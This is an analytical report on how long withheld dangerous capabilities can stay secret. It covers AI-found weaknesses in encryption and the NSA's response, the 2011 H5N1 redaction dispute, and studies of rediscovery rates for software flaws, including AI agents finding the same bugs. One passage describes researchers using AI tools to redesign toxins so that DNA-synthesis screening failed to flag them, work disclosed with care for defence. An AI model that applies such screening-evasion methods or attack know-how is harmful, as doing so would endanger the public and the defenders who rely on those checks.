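The entry for academics rests on Christopher Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). Soghoian, an independent security expert, writes that academic cryptographers have largely kept quiet and that, as he understands it, those who know about the weaknesses are "sworn to secrecy". If they speak, they risk losing access to information about the biggest event in their field during their careers. Their silence matters more than that of most other holders because the public would normally ask them whether to worry.

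Soghoian also asks whether the NSA knew about the weaknesses before the companies did. The question is fair, because the NSA employs many mathematicians and GCHQ once kept a similar discovery secret for decades. In 2005 the NSA urged everyone to adopt elliptic-curve cryptography, and in 2015 it told those who had not yet switched not to spend much on it. The reason it gave in 2015, the coming of quantum computers, is enough to explain the change, though some people may still find it suspicious.

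Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, gave a little evidence to the contrary when he told journalists that the "discovery is new". He may have meant only that it was new to him, and anyone who could settle the question has a security clearance and so probably cannot discuss it publicly.

### Four days of official statements

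The public learned of the findings on 2 December, when the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems now in use. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

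Eight technology companies endorsed the NSA's guidance that day, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple, Microsoft and Cloudflare (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote on X that the company had received a briefing, that the matter was serious, and that people should assume it affected both RSA and elliptic curves, the two methods that protect most of the web. He soon retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines (Shostack, 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*). Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. How much the other endorsers knew is unclear.

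The statements caused alarm because people had speculated in the previous week that AI was close to solving P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Some answers to it could undermine much of modern encryption. The lattice papers then appeared, and many readers could not tell whether the NSA was referring to those or to something else. Bitcoin, which relies on cryptographic signatures, fell sharply in price, and shares in cybersecurity companies rose.

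Whitehouse cleared up part of the confusion on 3 December, when he told journalists that the weakness affected other algorithms "currently in use" and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse's agency had heard about the weakness from its American partner through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms, and he referred journalists to the NSA when they asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness.

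An ally's code-breaking agency learned of the discovery through a secret channel, and the foreign public from a press briefing. Britain could confirm that the discovery was real but left the decision about disclosure to Washington.

NIST sets the encryption standards that American businesses and civilian agencies follow, so it was the natural body to explain the problem. In a short statement late on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's published research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to move to them faster and promised a faster timetable for retiring older methods. But it did not name any affected algorithms, and Soghoian points out that its confidence seems to concern only the lattice papers. NIST may have known more than it wrote, because the companies had been briefing its AI testing centre.

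On 5 December the companies published a joint statement, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, published his own at the same time. A US official told Axios that "people don't need to hoard food". The companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, and that the post-quantum standards rest on different principles and do not have these weaknesses.

### Guesses about the affected algorithms

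Officials and companies have not named the weakened algorithms, and every name in circulation is a guess or a rumour. The leading guess is elliptic-curve cryptography with 256-bit keys. It works like the key exchange that Williamson, Diffie and Hellman invented, but the two sides move between points on a curve instead of multiplying numbers. These moves are harder for an attacker to reverse than the multiplication, so the keys can be much shorter. Two curves of this size, P-256 and Curve25519, secure a large share of web connections.

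Within hours of the NSA's advisory, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda guessed that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) starts from the NSA's instruction that operators look for algorithms missing from its approved lists. The NSA's examples were every elliptic curve except two larger ones, along with some older methods that few people still use. It did not flag RSA, and even offered 3,072-bit RSA as a temporary substitute. The NSA also accepted a method that combines Curve25519 with ML-KEM, although it had previously opposed such combinations. Valsorda took this as a sign of great haste.

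He also guessed that the attack runs on ordinary computers. A new quantum attack would be a serious threat only if quantum computers had also improved a great deal, and nobody had announced such an improvement.

His reading is plausible, but the list is weaker evidence than it looks. Matishak and Martin note that none of the listed algorithms is approved for US national security systems, so the NSA may have been restating its existing policy. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA usually recommends one algorithm from each family and leaves out the rest, whether or not they are secure. We can infer from the decision to allow the combined method that the NSA is in a hurry, but not what it is worried about.

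Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, but cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They call a cipher broken once someone can attack it with noticeably less work than its designers promised, even if no existing computer could finish the attack. Bellovin also suspects that some elliptic curves are affected, and he infers from the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA that AI has made no progress on factoring large numbers. Prince, however, first advised assuming that RSA was affected too. Prince had received a briefing and Bellovin apparently had not, but Prince may just have been advising caution.

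The NSA, which had refused to give Hellman a list of sensitive topics, had to publish a list this time because defenders cannot replace encryption without knowing where to start. Foreign intelligence services can read the list as closely as Valsorda did.

### Did the NSA ask or order?

Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 6 December that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research "at the request of the NSA" (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One of the two said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google had more or less stopped in November. VandeHei also describes a request, attributing it to the Trump administration, but could not tell whether every company had complied.

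The New York Times had reported a slightly narrower request three days earlier, one that would let some research continue. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays the Times's account that the NSA asked the two companies to stop and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency.

Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, writes that the NSA instructed the companies to stop, and Soghoian writes that it "has already shut down" the research. Soghoian cites the Reuters report for this, but Reuters described a request, and no formal order has come to light. The evidence therefore suggests that the companies agreed to pause the research.

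It is harder to judge how freely the companies agreed. Six months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn two models from all customers after a single letter from the Commerce Department. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how the government handled the encryption findings. A company that wants to release a model soon has a strong reason to agree to what the NSA asks.

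Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in their joint statement that they test their models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before release and to give defenders time. They did not mention a pause. Anthropic published the lattice papers well after its pause had reportedly begun, so either it had those results by October or the pause did not cover publication.

### The NSA's proposed rules

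Reuters' sources described three measures that the NSA is considering and has shared with the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances to do sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would have to limit how far commercial users can use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant AI-assisted code-breaking findings.

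Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them, though the Commerce Department has usually handled controls on cryptography. A clearance requirement would be the strictest American limit on cryptographic technology since the export rules of the 1990s.

The companies brought their findings to the government before anyone required them to. On 5 December they announced that they were strengthening safeguards to stop both their commercial and their internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A commercial model may therefore refuse to help an independent cryptographer test a cipher, even with no new rule in force. The companies' most capable models remain available only to their own staff.

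The clearance requirement would change more, because it would decide who may do the research. Officials normally grant clearances only to American citizens, but AI companies employ cryptographers from all over the world. The companies would have to seek exemptions or give the work to Americans. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work, which they could then not legally read. In June Commerce had briefly barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using certain models. A clearance rule could permanently bar some foreign staff from a subject on which they may be the leading experts.

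Early access to findings could also help the NSA spy on other countries until they replace the weak encryption. The agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American government systems, and it has the same interest in recorded foreign messages that it fears others have in American ones. Nobody has reported that the NSA is using the 2026 findings to spy, and doing so might still take more computing power than anyone can spare. But the proposal would always make the NSA among the first to know about a finding, and the agency has a reason to want findings kept secret for a long time.

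On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to settle "who sees what when". A day earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed a warning from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. These views are compatible, because Altman was talking mainly about who handles findings and Goldwasser about whether to look for them. The NSA's pause and its proposed clearances affect both the research and the handling of its findings.

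### Should the details wait until people have switched?

There is a good case for keeping the methods secret for a while, because publishing them now would help attackers much more than it would help defenders. Replacing encryption takes years, and some of it is in equipment that nobody will update until the equipment wears out. Replacing signatures is harder still, because a system stays open to forgery as long as it accepts even one old, weak certificate. Defenders don't need to know the methods, because the remedy is to move to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the instructions for doing so are the same whatever the weakness turns out to be.

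The difficulty is how long "for a while" would have to be. Different organisations plan to finish the switch at very different times.

| Systems | Target date |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own | First half of 2027, critical systems sooner |
| Those following Google's recommendation of March 2026 | 2029 |
| Highest-priority British systems | End of 2030 |
| High-value US systems under President Trump's June order | 2030 for keys, 2031 for signatures |
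| All US agencies under the same order | 2035 |

The two companies that know the methods intend to finish moving to post-quantum encryption years before almost everyone else. The people deciding how long to keep the methods secret will therefore soon no longer need the secrecy to protect them, though this is not sinister. The timetable NIST has promised may bring the American dates forward. Britain has not changed its dates, but Whitehouse said that they "aren't optional" and that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

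Keeping a weakness secret does little to protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted traffic now to read later. Switching to better encryption protects only new messages. For old ones, secrecy can only delay the reading, which helps if the contents stop mattering first. That may take a few years for a company's sales figures. The NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, according to Bellovin, and no embargo is likely to last that long.

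Soghoian's main objection to the NSA's plan is that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead, though a rival with an equally good model would still have to rediscover the weaknesses. Intelligence officials fear instead that China will steal the American work. A pause reduces that risk by leaving less to steal, but it doesn't protect the findings already on the companies' servers.

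*AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that both large companies and independent experts think research controls would harm national security. The companies have a commercial interest in avoiding such controls. Most of the independent experts don't, though many would lose access to work they want to do.

Soghoian objects to both the silence and the pause. He expects frightened organisations to rush their upgrades without the years of planning and testing that went into the Y2K fixes, and thinks hurried changes could take down important systems. He would brief cryptographers and let them talk, and would have NIST speak for the government instead of the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

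Naming the affected algorithms while keeping the methods secret would be a sensible compromise and would meet part of his objection. A bank deciding what to replace first needs to know whether its elliptic curves or its RSA keys are at risk. If Valsorda guessed right, hostile governments have probably drawn the same conclusion, so withholding the names protects very little. Some defenders are now spending their time on the wrong systems if his guess was wrong. Officials may know of a reason why even the names would reveal too much, but they have not given one.

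The pause could also do harm if it covers research on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the replacement standards that the world is now hurrying to adopt. Valsorda found the lattice papers reassuring because they suggested that AI companies had tried to break both standards with their best models and found no practical attack. If the pause covers this research, the companies with the strongest models have stopped testing the standards just as everyone has been told to rely on them.

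## Redaction in gain-of-function research

When officials announced in December 2026 that some of the internet's encryption was weak, they withheld the methods for breaking it. The US government tried something similar in 2011 with two papers on bird flu, but gave up within months because it could not find a workable way to get the full text only to the right people.

The conclusion of a redacted paper is enough to alarm the public, but to watch for a dangerous virus, health officials need the details the journal cut. A plan to redact therefore has to specify who keeps the complete version and decides who can read it.

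### Two papers on H5N1

H5N1 is a strain of influenza that mainly infects birds but can kill people. Health officials had worried since 1997 that it might start to spread from person to person. In 2006 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) convened a panel that called for experiments on how this could happen, and NIH then funded several. Ron Fouchier ran one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka ran another at the University of Wisconsin. By 2011 both had produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans.

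Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta that September. On 12 October, packages containing both manuscripts began to reach eight members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), with instructions to destroy the contents after review. The board advises the US government but cannot forbid anything. The rest of the board's 22 voting members and about two dozen advisers soon joined in, exchanging hundreds of emails and spending more than 24 hours on conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*.

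On 21 November the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. It had never asked for this before. In 2005 it had cleared two papers on recreating the 1918 flu virus, a decision its acting chair, Paul Keim, later had some regrets about. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked redaction but thought the new work was too easy to repeat, and he did not want to "put a recipe out there".

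By then, the two laboratories, the journals and more than 40 reviewers connected with the board had the recipe. Most of the flu researchers and health officials who might have used it had not seen it.

### Why no workable list emerged

The government accepted the board's advice in December. The editors of *Science* and *Nature* agreed to consider leaving out data, but only if flu researchers and surveillance teams around the world could still get it, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). In a statement included in a National Academies timeline, the government promised secure access for "those with a legitimate need". When the board asked about progress in March, it heard that officials had not yet found a way to provide that access.

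Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up such a system quickly. Redaction itself caused part of the export problem. A method that a journal had cut would not have counted as published, so sending it to a foreign laboratory might have required a licence. Under freedom-of-information laws, a foreign health ministry that received the full text might have had to give it to anyone who asked.

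Redaction also posed a diplomatic problem. In 2011, after years of argument, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) had agreed to share flu viruses and information about them. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, saw redaction as a decision to withhold information from them. An American list of approved readers would have let the US government choose which Indonesians could read about a threat to their own country. More time might have solved the legal problems, but the diplomatic problem would have remained as long as the US government chose the readers.

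The WHO brought 22 experts to Geneva in February. According to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), they included Fouchier, Kawaoka, representatives of the American institute that had funded them and a member of the board. dvm360's *WHO* (2012) reported that the group preferred delaying the papers to publishing them in part. The group also agreed to extend a voluntary pause in such experiments, which leading flu researchers had begun in January. Most of those present were flu researchers, so their support for full publication is not surprising.

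The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. By then redaction was effectively no longer an option, and members could vote only to publish each paper in full or not at all. They cleared Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and might help people track the virus in the wild. It also feared that withholding them would damage the international cooperation on which flu preparedness depends. The minority thought Fouchier's paper was directly usable and that his virus seemed as dangerous as the natural strain. It doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of the data soon. Both sides wanted a way to share sensitive findings with people with a legitimate need for them.

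The board's 12–6 vote was not a ruling on whether redaction had been necessary. Keim and several colleagues still preferred controlled access. Some members changed their minds because of new facts, including Fouchier's explanation that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than many had assumed. Some also had an awkward relationship with NIH, which managed the board, had paid for the research and funded many members. Michael Imperiale, who voted to publish both papers, admitted that the risk of offending a funder had crossed his mind, but said he followed his conscience.

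The board did keep one small redaction, advising Fouchier to leave out any additional information that would help someone make a more dangerous version of the virus. Michael Osterholm, a dissenting member, wrote in a leaked letter that Fouchier had described such a result at the meeting. Osterholm would not tell reporters whether the board's advice referred to that result, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. If it did, the 18 voting members and many of the roughly 60 officials watching them may also know the withheld result.

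Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June, after a dispute with his own government.

### The Dutch export licence

The American debate took the Dutch government by surprise. The government saw an export licence as its only instrument, according to slides from a Geneva meeting posted by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2021). Officials told Fouchier that he needed a licence before he could send his revised paper to *Science*, and he applied under protest. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) notes that he could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000 if he had sent it without one.

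Henk Bleker, the minister for agriculture and foreign trade, granted the licence in April 2012, as CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported. Refusing it could not have kept the work inside the Netherlands, because American reviewers had been reading an earlier version since the previous October, so Bleker was only deciding whether everybody else could read it.

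Erasmus went to court anyway, as a matter of principle. In September 2013 a Haarlem court ruled for the government, reasoning that publishing without a permit would have broken European rules on the spread of biological weapons, according to DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013). CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar future Dutch studies would also need permits.

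An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015. The court held that the lower court should never have taken up the question, because Fouchier had applied for his licence and received it. The decision left open whether a European government may require a licence for a scientific paper. The constitutional question in Bernstein's case also remained unsettled.

### Controlling grants instead of papers

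The board had wanted someone to review dangerous projects before they began, and on the first day of its March 2012 meeting the government issued a policy requiring agencies to identify and monitor such projects among those they fund. Officials had more power over grants than over manuscripts, because a journal can ignore an advisory board, but a scientist who ignores the terms of a grant can lose the money. If an agency refuses to fund an experiment and nobody else does it, there are no results to keep secret and no need for a list of who may see them. This is close to Bostrom's suggestion of investing less in certain discoveries.

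In 2014 the Obama administration paused gain-of-function research on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and a framework for reviewing individual proposals followed in 2017 (Reason, 2025). A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to end federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the broader policy.

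NIH released the replacement on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late, in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or making a vaccine less effective. Federal agencies may not fund research that has a substantial risk of producing one of these outcomes and could seriously harm society. If research only might fall into this category, agencies may fund it after an independent body has reviewed the plans to make sure it stays out.

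Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposals carry this risk. The review body can audit up to a quarter of the proposals declared free of it, and a laboratory that makes a false declaration can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the body and have until mid-January 2027 to put the rules into their grants. The funding suspension that began with the 2025 order continues until the guidance and the review process are in place.

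The new policy moves redaction to an earlier stage. A scientist's safety plan may have to include limits on sharing information, including warning a journal before submitting a manuscript. Officials can therefore make restrictions on the paper a condition of the grant, while the scientist still needs the money and has nothing to publish. Under the policy, universities and other funded institutions are also instructed to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security.

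Who learns about a dangerous experiment now depends largely on who pays for it.

| Kind of work | Is it allowed under the 2026 policy? | Who must be told under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Federally funded and dangerous | No | The funding agency, within 24 hours if a project unexpectedly becomes dangerous |
| Federally funded and possibly dangerous | After review | The institution's reviewers, the funding agency and the independent body |
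| Paid for by others, at an institution with federal life-science funding | Yes, though the government urges the institution to stop dangerous work | The main federal funder, once a year |
| Paid for by others, at an American institution with no federal funding | Yes, though the government urges equivalent oversight | Nobody |
| Done abroad without American money | The policy does not apply | Nobody |

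The U.S. government concedes in a footnote that it needs new law to stop all such work by American organisations. Under this policy, a company that takes no federal money can do the research and keep the results as a trade secret without reporting to anyone, although other federal rules cover laboratories that handle certain listed pathogens, whoever funds them. When a university reports privately funded work, the agency treats the report as proprietary business information where appropriate, so other scientists may not learn that the work exists.

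Work done abroad may be even harder to track. The US government had influence over a Rotterdam laboratory's paper in 2011 because NIH had helped fund the research and an American journal planned to publish it. If the laboratory had used Dutch money and chosen a European journal, American officials might not have seen the method until it was published. Scientists also keep what they have learned when a grant ends, and they can take it to another employer or country.

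The policy mostly exempts research done only on computers, even when the software designs new biological agents. It applies once a scientist proposes to make one in a laboratory, or if the work involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government will monitor the use of AI in hazardous biology but has not banned it. If an AI model produces a dangerous design, the researchers and a journal may again have to decide what to publish and who should receive the details they withhold.

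### A list that did work

Authors and a journal had already faced that decision once. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for part of a toxin or a pathogen. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that the software no longer recognised it. They sent their designs to four companies, and virtually all of the designs passed the checks, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). Nobody made the proteins, so it is not known how many would have been toxic.

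The researchers treated this as a zero-day vulnerability and first had to decide whom they could safely tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they reasoned that anyone able to repeat the work within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be included. Jacob Beal, who develops screening software, said there was no point in building a door behind someone "already in the room". A White House biosecurity official who saw an early draft advised them not to distribute it.

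The companies made a first fix within a week or two. The team then spent months testing the software on variants of 72 proteins and improving it. In about July 2024, it gave the industry's international consortium the details of the flaw and the fix. The improved software caught almost all the designs most likely to be dangerous. Agreeing on what to publish took far longer than the fix, between a year and a half and two years, Wittmann recalled on a Microsoft podcast.

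*Science* rejected the first version of the paper by Wittmann and colleagues because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce. The researchers faced the same conflict as the board in 2011, since the details scientists need to repeat the work also help people who want to misuse it. They put more of the data into the paper and gave the most sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. *Science* published the paper in October 2025.

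IBBIS sorts the material into three tiers by how much it could help someone planning harm. The lowest tier contains the redesigned protein sequences. The next adds whether the screening software caught each one, and the highest contains the computer code. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality before they receive anything.

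Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said on the podcast that the team had asked what should disqualify an applicant and expected to admit everyone else. Applicants need a reason for wanting the data and either a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites a reply. Microsoft provided an endowment to keep the arrangement running indefinitely. The rules allow IBBIS to release material once the danger has passed and provide for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

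Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues used the arrangement again in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), withholding their supplementary data and directing readers to IBBIS. There seems to be no public count of the requests IBBIS has granted or refused. The list has worked in that the authors, a leading journal and a custodian agreed on it and put it into use, which nobody managed in 2012, but it is unknown whether it has stopped anyone dangerous.

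The biggest difference from 2012 is probably that the defenders already had a fix. Screening companies could install the new software without reading the restricted files, so a slow or mistaken decision by IBBIS would do them little harm. For H5N1, the board judged the available countermeasures inadequate for a widespread outbreak, and the people tracking the virus wanted the details that the government planned to restrict.

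A leak of the restricted material would also be less dangerous. A skilled person could rebuild most of it from freely available tools, so IBBIS mainly denies attackers a shortcut. In 2011, the board was trying to protect what it saw as a recipe for a possible pandemic, and a single leak might have been a catastrophe. A list with occasional mistakes is therefore tolerable for the IBBIS material but would be much harder to defend for the 2011 research.

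The authors also wanted a list and spent well over a year on the question of disclosure, whereas redaction was imposed on Fouchier and Kawaoka, and American officials had about four months to make it work. Who ran the list mattered too. Applicants to IBBIS deal with a non-profit under a private agreement, so no government has to tell another which of its scientists may read a paper. This does not remove every legal difficulty, since a public university that receives the files might still face a freedom-of-information request.

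Keim complained in 2012 that the government's new policy did not require review by disinterested people, and a milder version of that complaint applies to the IBBIS arrangement. Alexanian is one of the paper's authors, and Microsoft, which employs two other authors, paid for the endowment. Applicants who think a refusal is wrong are told to raise it with IBBIS.

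## How long the holders stay ahead

IBBIS can refuse to send someone its restricted files, but it cannot stop a skilled person from redesigning the same toxins with free software. Anyone who holds a withheld capability has the same problem, because other people can rediscover it, wait until they can afford to repeat the work, copy it from a model's outputs, or steal it.

### Rediscovery at a constant rate

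The simplest model of rediscovery assumes that outsiders have the same chance, r, of finding a secret each year. The chance that they miss it t years in a row is (1 − r)^t, so the chance that they have found it after t years is 1 − (1 − r)^t. If r is 10%, that chance is 19% after two years and 41% after five.

Two groups of researchers estimated r for software flaws in 2017. The lower estimate comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They studied 207 exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a computer. A private research group had collected the exploits between 2002 and 2016 and kept the flaws secret. Ablon and Bogart treat this group as a stand-in for a government's hackers. In a typical year, outsiders found and published 5.7% of the flaws that the group was still keeping secret.

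*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) covers 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, that people had reported to the makers of the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. The researchers counted how often two different parties reported the same flaw before the maker published a repair. In July 2017 they put the rate at 15% to 20% a year. They lowered the overall figure to 12.7% in October, after finding that many of the duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's own testing software or from one person reporting twice.

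| Estimate | Found again within a year | Found again within five years, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon | 5.7% | 25% |
| Herr and colleagues, October version | 12.7% | 49% |
| Herr and colleagues, July version, low end | 15% | 56% |
| Herr and colleagues, July version, high end | 20% | 67% |

The samples differ in ways that explain much of the gap. RAND's research group kept flaws that were useful for breaking in, and Ablon could count a rediscovery only if it became public. If a foreign intelligence agency found the same flaw and also kept quiet, the flaw counted as not rediscovered, so her 5.7% is best read as a minimum. The blogger hboeck objected that nobody can tell from such data how many of the flaws others had found. Ablon concedes that comparing several private collections would have been better.

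Herr and colleagues measured how often flaws were rediscovered in some of the world's most heavily searched software, using findings from people who wanted to report them, often for a reward. The rates ranged from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android. The OpenSSL figure is probably too low because the project kept poor records. For example, two teams found Heartbleed, its most notorious flaw, within days of each other, but OpenSSL credited only one.

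A constant rate is also only an approximation. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the duplicate reports came within a month of the first one. Several people find the easy flaws at about the same time, while flaws that are harder to find can stay secret for years. The five-year figures for Herr and colleagues are therefore probably too high for a secret that has lasted more than a few months.

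Ablon's figures vary in a similar way. A quarter of RAND's flaws became public within about 18 months, another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years, and the average was 6.9 years. At a constant rate, that average would mean that about 13.5% became public each year, which is much closer to Herr and colleagues' result than to 5.7%. This may be partly because 5.7% is a median, which is hardly affected by a few years in which many flaws came out.

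Both groups were cautious about applying their numbers to governments. In July, Herr and colleagues calculated that up to a third of the zero-days attackers were using might be rediscoveries of flaws the American government had kept secret. They removed the calculation in October because outsiders do not know how the flaws a government holds differ from everyone else's.

### AI agents find the same flaws

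Those rates date from before AI systems searched for flaws. Reports from 2026 suggest that rediscovery is now much faster, at least for the flaws that AI finds easily.

In April and May, open-source developers discussed the problem on a security mailing list under the heading *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. Greg KH (2026), who helps maintain the Linux kernel, wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs were reported to the project more than once. He thought the invalid reports were each wrong in a different way.

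People who find a software flaw usually agree to an embargo, keeping quiet about it until the maintainers have a fix ready. This works only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's record in finding and fixing flaws, describes a case from October in which three parties reported the same flaw within six weeks. The flaw was in PHP, a language that much of the web runs on, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with AI as already public.

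An experiment helps to explain the collisions. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, had ten AI models search 20 open-source projects as they stood in January 2025, then compared the results with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. When one of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, found a bug in all nine of the runs they compared, another model had an 87% chance of finding it too, compared with 5% for bugs that Luna never found.

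These were ordinary bugs, mostly not security flaws, and the projects used languages that rule out some of the most dangerous kinds. The pattern may still hold for security flaws. Paina and colleagues describe a stable core of bugs that almost every run finds and an apparently endless supply of rare ones. On average, only 57% of what one run of Luna reported turned up in another run.

An embargo protects little if most good models can find the withheld flaw, because anyone with such a model can probably find it within days. A flaw that few models can find may stay secret for years. A holder could get some idea of which kind it has by running several other models on the same code to see whether any of them finds the flaw.

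Routine maintenance will not remove many of these flaws either, because maintainers tend to fix different bugs from those that AI finds. Paina and colleagues estimate that at the current pace, more than two-thirds of the real bugs in the AI reports would stay unfixed for at least ten years. Attackers and defenders who use AI are therefore searching through much the same set of bugs, which shrinks slowly unless someone works through the reports.

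The number of searchers has also grown. If n equally good groups search independently, the chance that all of them miss a secret for t years is (1 − r)^(nt), where r is now each group's own rate. Doubling the number of groups squares the chance that the secret survives. At 12.7% a year, a secret has a 51% chance of lasting five years, and with twice as many groups it would have a 26% chance. Lbath and colleagues found 2.6 times as many credited finders in public records for the first ten months of 2026 as for the same months of 2025. The finders also reported more than twice as many flaws, so the number of finders per flaw rose much less.

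Flaws that have been kept secret for years are also less likely to stay secret. Where the age of the code is known, severe flaws at least ten years old surfaced 6 to 11 times as often between July and October 2026 as in 2025. RAND's research group had held a quarter of its collection of flaws for about ten years. A government with a similar collection has probably lost some of it this year.

Records of attacks so far show no sign of any of this. CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers have exploited. Lbath and colleagues found that among flaws listed within 90 days of their publication, the median time from publication to listing was two to five days in every year since 2022, with no trend. Attackers may not be using AI on a large scale yet, or they may be using it in ways the list misses. Duplicate reports come from people who report what they find, so they show how fast defenders rediscover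 a flaw but not how fast attackers do.

The same formula gives a rough test for the encryption methods that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret. Some of the most important British and American systems are due to switch to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030. For the methods to have an even chance of staying secret for those four years, r must be below 16% a year, or below 7.4% for them to have the same chance of lasting until the final American deadline in 2035. GCHQ's lead of more than six years suggests that such rates were possible when only a few academics were looking. In 2026 two companies separately found weaknesses within months, so a rate below 16% seems optimistic unless most other capable laboratories are not looking.

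### Falling costs

A secret also gets easier to rediscover as the search for it gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Pilz, Heim and Brown, distinguishes two effects of using computing power more efficiently. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer gets better performance for the same money (the performance effect).

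Suppose a large developer and a medium-sized one both want a dangerous capability. The large developer reaches it first because it can spend more. Later, better methods let the medium-sized developer reach it on a smaller budget, but by then the large developer has used the same methods to go well beyond that capability. The large developer is no longer the only one with the first capability, but it may have others that nobody else has.

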